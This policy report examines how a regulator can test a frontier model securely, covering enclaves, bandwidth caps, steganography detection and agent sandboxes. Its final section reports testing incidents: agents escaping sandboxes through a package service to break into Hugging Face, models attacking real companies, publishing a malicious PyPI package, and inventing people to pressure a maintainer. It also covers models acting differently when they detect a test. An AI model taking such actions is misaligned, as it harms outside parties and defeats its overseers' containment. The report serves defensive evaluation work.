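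The millionaires could read the whole program, but the company and the institute may not want to show each other all their code. The company's code could reveal how it designed Heron, and the institute's could reveal what its testers consider a warning sign. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations on an *allow-list*. The list contains elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts contain nothing else. The institute then knows that the company's hidden code cannot transmit the institute's questions, without knowing what that code calculates.

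That is a weaker guarantee than reading the code. The company could use ordinary arithmetic to make Heron answer more cautiously in the test than it will after release. The institute could hide pieces of the weights in a column of supposed scores. An output check can look for smuggled weights, but detecting a misleading model requires comparing it with the one on sale. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave sign the test results and the parties publish them in a public registry. Users could then verify that they are using the audited model, if the company's public service can also attest to what it is running.

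Allow-lists also take a lot of work. In the Gemini pilot, rewriting Google's code to use only open operations was too difficult, and the evaluator accepted some code it could not inspect.

### One changed line of test code

Suppose the institute has written a program that puts 400 biology questions to Heron and outputs the number of correct answers. The company has approved it, and both sides have recorded the hash they expect, which begins with 7c1e.

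The evening before the test, one of the institute's evaluators decides that a total score won't be enough to explain Heron's mistakes. The evaluator changes one line of the program so that it also saves the probabilities Heron assigns to each possible next word. The company had approved only a score, and these probabilities reveal more about the model.

When the enclave starts, its report contains a hash beginning with b094. The chip is genuine, the nonce is correct and the firmware is up to date, but the hash is wrong. The company's software withholds the key for Heron's weights, so the enclave can't decrypt its copy of them. The institute's software should also withhold the questions, because it checks for the same approved hash. This second check would matter more if an intruder had changed the line to steal the questions.

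The hash shows that something has changed, but not what or why. A corrected spelling mistake would have caused the same refusal. If the report lists each layer separately, the company can at least see that the change is in the test program and not in the operating system, but its engineers have to compare the two versions to find out more. The evaluator can then restore the old line, which brings back the old hash, or the company can approve the new line and record the new hash. When testers have less than a week, another round of review could use up much of their time, so approving a few likely variations in advance would make sense.

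The refusal works differently if the institute uploads its program after the enclave has started, as PySyft allows. The launch hash then covers PySyft but not the test program, so it stays the same when the evaluator changes the line. PySyft itself has to block the altered program because the company hasn't approved it. The company is relying on PySyft as well as the chip, and should examine PySyft just as carefully.

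### Collusion, flaws and interruptions

An enclave cannot protect its users if the operator and the manufacturer work together. A cloud provider and a chip company have little reason to risk their businesses by stealing from a customer, but a government operator may be able to pressure the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so a foreign developer might doubt that their chips would protect its model from the US government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips.

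The separation can also weaken when one company takes on several roles. In the Gemini pilot, Google's model was tested on Google's cloud, and Google's services both signed and verified the enclave's report. That doesn't mean Google cheated, but the regulator should either check the report or choose someone independent to do it.

Accidental flaws in the trusted computing base are a more ordinary danger. Google's engineers spent five months in 2025 examining version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module. They found five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities. It is reassuring that outsiders found them, but the review also shows how much can be wrong with software built for security. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so it is harder for outsiders to examine.

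Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, attestation lets customers check whether a machine has the fix. For one flaw in AMD's technology, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the minimum firmware versions that contain the fix, and customers can look for these versions in the enclave's report. The company can therefore refuse to send Heron to a machine with older firmware. Attestation does not protect against flaws that only an attacker knows about.

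Enclaves also can't guarantee that a test will finish, because the operator can still cut the power or refuse to start the machine.

### Models that need many GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so an enclave has to cover several GPUs and the connections between them. The H100 does not protect the direct links between GPUs, so secure traffic has to go through the CPU. Alternatively, operators can assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer.

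The B300 encrypts the direct links between GPUs and allows enclaves of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran calculations across two GPUs in one enclave. They also started enclaves with four, but did not run calculations on four or eight. The operator's software sets up the links and decides where traffic between the GPUs can go, but Yin and Wang note that the enclave's attestation report covers neither that software nor its routing tables. A company could therefore verify every GPU and still have to trust the operator about how they are connected.

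A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights would take up most of that before processing any input. Trask and colleagues expect tests of frontier models to need many connected servers, which they leave for future work.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The rack could hold much larger models, but the company would have to verify far more components. According to the description of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on this technology, it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Until outsiders have tested such a rack as thoroughly as the H100, regulators will have better evidence for enclaves on a single GPU than for the hardware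 the largest models need.

### Who should house the machines

Attackers with physical access have defeated the protections of current enclaves, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both treat such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. An enclave therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but not against a determined host that controls the building.

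Custody of the machines still matters when the test runs in an enclave. A host that tampered with them could get at the other side's secrets, and a company that obtained the signing keys could forge the report of what ran and invent the results. Neither side should have sole control of the machines when a lot depends on the test.

A neutral host would help, as would a room that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both parties to an international agreement can physically secure. The idea also suits a regulator and a developer. Each could put its own lock on the cage and its own camera in the room, so that neither could open a machine without the other noticing. Better tamper-proofing would make joint guarding less necessary, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection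 against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

### The air-gapped alternative

Governments can also protect a model without enclaves by using an *air-gapped* facility, whose computers have no connection to outside networks. Guards control who enters, and the government vets the staff and searches them for storage devices. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and then ran OpenAI's o3 model there for national security research. This shows that a leading developer will let its model run in a closed government facility, although the laboratory was not testing o3 for a regulator.

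| | Enclave in an ordinary data centre | Air-gapped facility without enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Nobody, as long as the enclave's protection holds | Staff with enough access |
| Evidence of what ran | A signed report that the company can check remotely | Logs, and the word of staff or observers |
| Size of model | Limited by how many GPUs the enclave can cover | Limited by how many machines the facility has |
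| Protection against physical tampering | Weak | Guards, locks and searches |
| Protection if the model tries to reach the internet | Depends on software and network settings | No outside connection to use |

For the largest models, an air-gapped facility is more practical today. It works with ordinary hardware, and the institute's staff can examine the model's internals without first getting every line of code approved. But the company has to trust those staff with a readable copy of its weights, and it has no independent proof of what they ran.

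A guarded, air-gapped facility can also run the model inside an enclave if the model fits. Guards make physical tampering harder, and the enclave keeps staff from reading the weights. The air gap complicates attestation because the usual GPU check contacts NVIDIA's servers for reference values and a list of revoked certificates. Staff would have to bring in recent copies of both. They would also have to carry the company's nonce in and the signed report out, or let a company representative check the report inside.

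## Limits on taking weights, data and results out

The institute needs the results of its tests on Heron, so even an air-gapped facility must have a way to get them out, whether by cable or by a person carrying a disk. Heron's weights, the institute's secret questions and personal data could leave by the same route. The weights are far larger than the rest, so a limit on how much data can leave protects them well. Questions and personal data are small enough to pass under almost any limit, so people have to check the contents of the files.

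### Ports, disks and one-way links

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A limit on the network therefore cannot stop somebody from copying the model if they can plug a card into the server. The institute has to disable unused ports, remove wireless hardware and make sure nobody can be alone with the machines.

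*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for companies that expect attacks from the most capable states. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms where protected models run, and requires people to work there in pairs. The camera ban matters because network controls can't stop someone from photographing a screen.

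A *data diode* is a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. An inward diode lets the institute bring in questions and software updates without letting anything out. An outward diode lets results leave without giving an attacker a way to send commands in. It doesn't restrict what goes out, so outgoing data needs a separate limit.

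### The bandwidth calculation

The time a file takes to cross a link depends on its size and the speed of the link:

time = size / rate

If Heron has a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Test results are much smaller than the weights. Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and take up about four bytes each. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each come to about 4 megabytes, so the weights are 250,000 times larger.

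| Speed of the link | A thousand answers (4 megabytes) | Heron's weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.03 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 3 seconds | 9.3 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 minutes | 2.5 years |

Over a link limited to 100 kilobits per second, the institute would get its answers in five minutes, but a thief would need 2.5 years to copy the weights out. By then the test would be long over and Heron would probably be out of date. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) made an early version of the argument that a slow enough link forces a thief to attempt a physical attack.

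The cap on outgoing data should be in hardware, because an intruder who takes over the server can change a software setting. As Gloria Z points out, a cable can carry only a limited amount of data even when every security protocol has failed. Thiergart and colleagues also want the cap in hardware, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft.

The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. If 10,000 servers each have their own slow link, a thief can take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the link that connects it to the outside, and a regulator could apply its cap there.

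The calculation assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve all the times in the last column, though it would probably reduce the model's quality. The institute should therefore set the cap with a wide margin.

Capping outgoing data is harder for companies that sell access to a model than for a test environment. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that such companies often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A cap that allows this much traffic would also let a thief take the weights within days or weeks. A test environment has only one customer, and a very low cap does little harm as long as that customer needs only text and scores.

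### Recordings of internal activity

The calculation gives a different result when testers have white-box access. To look for signs of deception, they may want to record Heron's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Suppose Heron has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = about 3.3 megabytes per token

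A recording of a million tokens takes up 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the weights. The recording becomes larger than the weights after about 305,000 tokens, or roughly 300 of the thousand answers. Any link fast enough to export the recording would also be fast enough for someone to steal the model.

Token probabilities fall in between. If Heron has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing every probability at two bytes each takes 200 kilobytes per generated token. A million tokens would produce 200 gigabytes, which would take about six months to transfer at 100 kilobits per second. If the testers keep only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the file shrinks to around 120 megabytes and takes under three hours to transfer.

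Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must be exported. Where it isn't, they ask for other controls. They place all work that needs the weights, including research on a model's internals, in isolated networks called "Weight Enclaves", which are different from the hardware enclaves inside chips. Staff analyse the data there and export only summaries. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted disks under guard, which gives people a chance to ask why someone wants to move so much data.

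### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the most widely used scale for protecting weights. It defines five levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of limits on copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encryption, restricted access and a log of who used the weights |
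| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and strict rules on carrying data out of the room |

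In its report, last revised in June 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard for SL5 in March 2026, hoping that companies could reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

The rate cap was one of the most disputed measures among the experts RAND consulted. Some thought it extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The worry about legitimate work applies more to a company with millions of customers, or to researchers who need activations, than to an institute that exports a few megabytes.

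RAND also warns that strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A regulator with a perfect network cap could still lose the weights through a forgotten backup. If the company protects Heron at SL3 and the institute protects it only at SL2, a thief will prefer to steal it from the institute.

### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the machine running Heron can steal data without sending a suspicious file. Models usually pick each token partly at random from several plausible ones, and the thief can use these choices to encode a message, a technique called *steganography*. For example, the choice of "big" over "large" in an answer about cell biology could transmit one bit. A human reviewer would see only a normal answer, and filters that look for odd strings of numbers or unlikely wording can miss the message too.

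Rinberg and colleagues try to detect such messages by repeating the model's work. The model's random choices come from a *seed*, a starting number for the random-number generator, so a trusted second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. Checking a finished answer is faster than writing one because the machine can process all the answer's tokens at once.

The two machines still disagree occasionally, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The detector has to tolerate these mismatches, so a thief can hide stolen data in them. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could get out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. If a company sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper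 is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, which it gives as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text.

False alarms were a serious weakness of the 2025 detector. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran it on streams of 250 responses and counted an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. The alarm rule may be partly responsible. They had to choose it themselves because the earlier paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time. Warr worked on both papers, so the correction comes from the same research effort.

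Their new method treats each response as a small piece of evidence. It first measures how often honest responses contain mismatches, including the rarer ones that rounding can't easily explain. It then keeps a running score that rises when these mismatches become more frequent than in honest responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts. On four models, it detected the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 responses and raised no false alarms.

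This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software resemble those used to calibrate the detector. An institute that asks about pathogens or tries to break safeguards would have to calibrate it on similar prompts. The researchers calibrated it with 250 honest responses per model, which is manageable even in a short test.

In the second attack, the thief knows the seed and changes a token only where the top two candidates are almost tied. On one of the models, this attack went undetected for all 250 responses at about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need more than 260 trillion tokens to steal Heron's weights. But a million tokens would carry nearly 4 kilobytes, enough for a page of notes on how the company trained the model.

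An institute that exports only 4 megabytes doesn't need this kind of checking to protect the weights. Even if its results consisted entirely of stolen weights, the thief would have only 0.0004% of Heron. Checking is more useful when testers outside the environment send Heron a large number of prompts over a network. It also has drawbacks, because the second machine needs its own copy of the weights and whoever runs it can see the institute's questions.

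### Secrets too small for a cap

An encryption key is perhaps the most dangerous small file. Suppose somebody copied the encrypted weights while the company was sending them to the institute. That copy is useless without the key, but a typical key has only 256 bits. A table showing whether Heron got each of 400 questions right or wrong contains 400 bits, so somebody could manipulate it to carry the whole key. A total score between 0 and 400 contains fewer than 9 bits. The total is safer to release, but the reader learns much less from it about what Heron can do.

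The better defence is to keep the key away from anything that produces results. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to store their keys in a separate protected component that the host computer can't read. A thief who controlled the test program would then have no key to hide in the table.

Some secrets about training methods can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because a model's architecture is much harder to contain, and an engineer can carry it out in memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to such know-how, with five levels of its own and 44 ways it might leak.

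Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people see all of it. The institute could let one team study Heron's internals and another run the biology questions, and give neither the full design. This weakens the research, because testers who know how a model was built are better at explaining its behaviour. The highest levels also restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would make it harder for a public institute to recruit specialists.

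Results can also help someone imitate the model, and a cap on transfer speed does little to prevent this. A link of 100 kilobits per second, running continuously for four weeks, carries about 30 gigabytes. That is only 3% of Heron's weights, but it is enough for 7.5 billion tokens of text, which would be a very large training set for a competing model. The institute therefore needs to limit the total as well as the rate. If it expects to export 4 megabytes, it could set the limit for the whole test at 10 megabytes.

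Other measures depend on supervision and contracts. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording testers' sessions, reviewing the pattern of their queries and prohibiting them from collecting data for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the test environment. That reasoning is valuable to people trying to imitate the model, but testers may also find signs of deception in it, so they would have to read it inside the environment.

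None of these controls can remove what a tester has learned. The institute can vet its staff, limit what each of them sees and make them sign confidentiality agreements. But someone who spends a month studying Heron will leave with a better idea of how to build a similar model.

### The institute's questions

The concern with the institute's questions is that the company will see them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure testing protect the developer and neglect the evaluator. They compare a developer that prepares its model for a known test with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

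Evaluators already hold back material for this reason. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Some developers promise not to retain what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that they keep this promise.

Running the test on the institute's machines removes the most obvious leak, but smaller ones remain. Four hundred questions of 150 tokens each take up about 240 kilobytes, which would cross even the slowest link in the table in 20 seconds. The questions could get out in a crash report that the company's software sends automatically, or in a log that an engineer takes home to fix a fault. The institute should turn off automatic reports and read every log before the company gets it.

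The company also has a fair reason to watch the testers, since they should run only the tests it agreed to. But anyone who watches closely enough will see their questions. One way to avoid this is to approve code from an agreed list of operations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest having a neutral third party watch the testers instead.

After the test, the company will want examples of Heron's dangerous answers so that it can fix the model. Each example reveals the test question that prompted it, so the institute can write some questions specifically to share and keep the rest secret for testing the next model.

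### Personal data

Personal data can enter the environment in two ways. Heron may have memorised names and telephone numbers from its training data, and the institute may bring in real conversations to see how the model responds to users. The simplest protection is to remove names and other identifying details before the data comes in. In an EU regulatory sandbox, Article 59 of the AI Act adds further conditions.

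Staff then have to check what goes out. Software can search transcripts for telephone numbers and addresses, but it may miss a description of a rare illness in a small town that identifies one person. Tables of statistics can also identify people if a row covers only one or two individuals. The institute can merge such rows or use *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise to published figures to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record was included. The noise makes the figures less accurate, especially for small groups.

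### Reviewing the results

Every result has to pass an output check, which is much easier if both sides agree on a format beforehand. The institute might allow a form with the name of each test, the number of questions and a score rounded to the nearest percentage point. Software can then reject anything that doesn't fit. Rounding also leaves less room for hidden messages, which a thief could otherwise put in the tenth decimal place of a score without anyone noticing.

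Free text needs a human reviewer, and statistical agencies and medical databases have long used trained staff to check it. The institute's reviewer would look for dangerous biological information and personal details, and the company's would look for trade secrets. At SL4, RAND includes an enforced delay so that no file can leave before someone has reviewed it.

The company's reviewer has a conflict of interest. If the company can block any result, it can block embarrassing ones by calling them trade secrets. A sensible rule would let the company object to particular passages but never to the score or the institute's conclusion, and would have a neutral reviewer decide disputes. The rule should also set a deadline for the company's review, so that it can't block results by delaying.

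### What testers lose and how they can work inside

Strict output checks make tests worse. Bucknall and colleagues explain that without word probabilities, evaluators need more runs to get a precise result and can't calculate some standard measures. One is the Brier score, which shows whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Testers who can export only totals can't show colleagues a strange answer that didn't fit any category. If every error message has to be reviewed, debugging that would otherwise take an hour can take days.

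A *mock interface* solves much of the debugging problem. It accepts the same commands as the real system but runs on a small public model or invented data, like the dummy models in OpenMined's software. Testers write their programs outside the secure environment, where they can see every error, and take them in once they work. However, a program that works on a small model may still fail on one spread over dozens of chips, and testers can't use the mock to prepare for behaviour that only Heron shows.

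Testers can analyse probabilities and activations where they are held instead of exporting them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters.

For example, the testers might train a *probe*, a simple program that uses Heron's activations to predict whether the model encodes the correct answer to a question it got wrong. The activations would fill terabytes, but they never leave the test environment. A probe that reads one layer has about 16,384 numbers and takes up 33 kilobytes. The finding, such as that the probe was right 87% of the time, fits on one line of the approved form. The institute should release that line but keep the probe inside, because the probe would reveal the width of Heron's layers.

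This works best when testers know what they are looking for. When researching a model's internals, they often start by browsing through examples until they see a pattern, which they can't specify on a form in advance. The institute therefore needs a workplace inside the environment, with screens, analysis software and enough computing power for testers to follow up an idea on the same day.

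## Keeping the model under test from acting on outside systems

Limits on outgoing data protect Heron's weights, but they do little to stop Heron from breaking into someone else's computer during a test, because the commands for an attack may take up only a few kilobytes.

A language model on its own only produces text. To find out whether Heron can hack, the institute turns it into an *agent* by connecting it to a program that runs the commands Heron writes and returns the results. The usual exercise is a *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which the agent must break into a target machine and find hidden text. Testers often turn off the filters that block hacking in the public version. The agent may then be skilled at hacking, under instructions to attack, and able to work for more than a day without further guidance. If the test environment has a gap, the agent may attack real organisations.

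### The parts of a software sandbox

A software sandbox runs the agent's commands on separate machines, usually virtual ones that testers can delete afterwards. These machines should have no route to the server that holds the weights or to the institute's office network. The agent's targets are in a *cyber range*, a simulated network with made-up companies, servers and staff accounts. Passwords and keys in the range should work only there, because an agent that gets stuck is likely to try any credential it finds.

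The institute also needs a log of every command and network connection, stored where the agent can't edit it. A person or a program has to check the log during the test, since reading it afterwards can't prevent the agent's actions. The institute must also have a stop switch and a rule about who uses it and when.

Most sandboxes have exceptions to their isolation, and each one is a possible way out for the model. Agents often need to install software, so testers connect them to a server that supplies it. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the sandbox needs a connection to those too.

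### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through such an exception. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep agents off the internet. The agents could use Artifactory, an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet for them. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet themselves, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks.

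The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. Willison (2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its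 own and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents only on 20 July, after a new alert the day before.

The tasks contributed to the agents' behavior. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have no known solution. The agents had set up a message board inside Artifactory, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

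OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It also requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is optimistic because engineers had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. A new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

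### Irregular's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in the 141,006 runs reviewed. All three involved environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

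In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

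The search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January after it could not abort its task, and this went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the incident on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no other case as severe.

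In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded instead that the models had dismissed good evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. A tester therefore can't rely on a model to stop by itself, even if it has done so once.

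Irregular's environments also caused problems for Meta and Google. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

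In Google's case, Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model stopped each time it realised the company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information. Google publicly confirmed the case only in September, after a newspaper reported it. Google says it informed the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

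Irregular says all the affected developers heard about the problem in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, so Meta and Google may have learned of their own cases because Anthropic went looking. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is accurate but hardly reassuring, because the models could get online without escaping. Semafor also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models got online in Irregular's tests, but Irregular's mistake doesn't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, which began on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

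### The UK institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident without any network fault. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, but did not tell them to stay away from real people and websites.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being careful rather than on any technical barrier.

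This behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI responded. But nobody had been watching the runs live, and the behaviour had gone on for three days before the alert.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block an action. It will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, because some prompts had led the agents to conclude wrongly that this was impossible.

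### Whether a regulator could have prevented the incidents

In all of these cases, testers wanted to see a model's full hacking ability and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have, so the test environment had to make up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and lacked clear limits in the prompt, checks that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene. AISI also lacked clear limits in the prompt and monitoring that could intervene. Tasks that agents could not solve, or believed they could not, contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI and in some of Anthropic's runs.

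Whether a regulator-run environment would have helped depends mainly on whether it had an internet connection.

| Case | How the agent got online | In an air-gapped government facility | In a government facility with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta and Google | A setup error in Irregular's environments | Prevented | The same error could happen |
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in the package service | Hugging Face safe, but the facility's own network at risk | The same flaws could be there |
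| AISI | A deliberate decision | Prevented, if staff loaded the tools beforehand | This is what happened |

Public ownership alone would not have prevented any of these incidents. A government institute that hired Irregular would probably have got the same open connection, and AISI, a government body, made its own mistakes with both the prompts and the network. The air gap is what prevents such incidents, and a developer could build one too.

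If the institute holds Heron's weights and runs the model inside its facility, the sandbox needs no outside connection, whereas it needs at least one to reach a model on the developer's servers. But a hacking agent and the weights are then in the same building, and OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. The institute would have to separate the range from the machine holding the weights as carefully as it separates the building from the internet.

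A regulator might also be quicker to stop a test, since it has no product to launch, but the evidence for this is thin. AISI acted within an hour, but it was responding to traffic its staff had not expected, whereas OpenAI's staff on 27 June had to judge an agent that was supposed to be carrying out attacks.

### Realism against containment

AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A model that can't look up a manual or download a tool may seem less dangerous than it is. This is a reasonable argument for testing with more than an empty network, but AISI could have supplied many of the tools from a local copy. That copy should be on a disk with no internet connection, because OpenAI's agents got out through a package service that was connected to the internet.

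Another argument for realistic tests is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using this result to predict how they would behave on real systems. Its pre-release tests had also failed to reveal misalignment as severe as the accidents did, which is probably the best evidence that closed tests miss something important.

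The case for closed networks is that open ones put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Testers also repeat these exercises hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear. And a real internet connection does not guarantee that a model will accept its situation as real. Mythos 5 had such a connection, which put outsiders at risk, but it still argued that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026.

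The argument for a closed network seems stronger for measuring hacking skill, because testers can bring in most of what an agent needs. It is harder to use a closed network to study how a model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The accidents provided evidence of this behavior, but a regulator can't plan to repeat them.

Testers are now trying to keep some realism while tightening limits on the model. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the evaluation, so a model answering a quiz about malware needs less isolation than an agent running malware. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, keeps the model outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands the model issues. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. Such controls can, for example, let an agent reach one approved site and nothing else.

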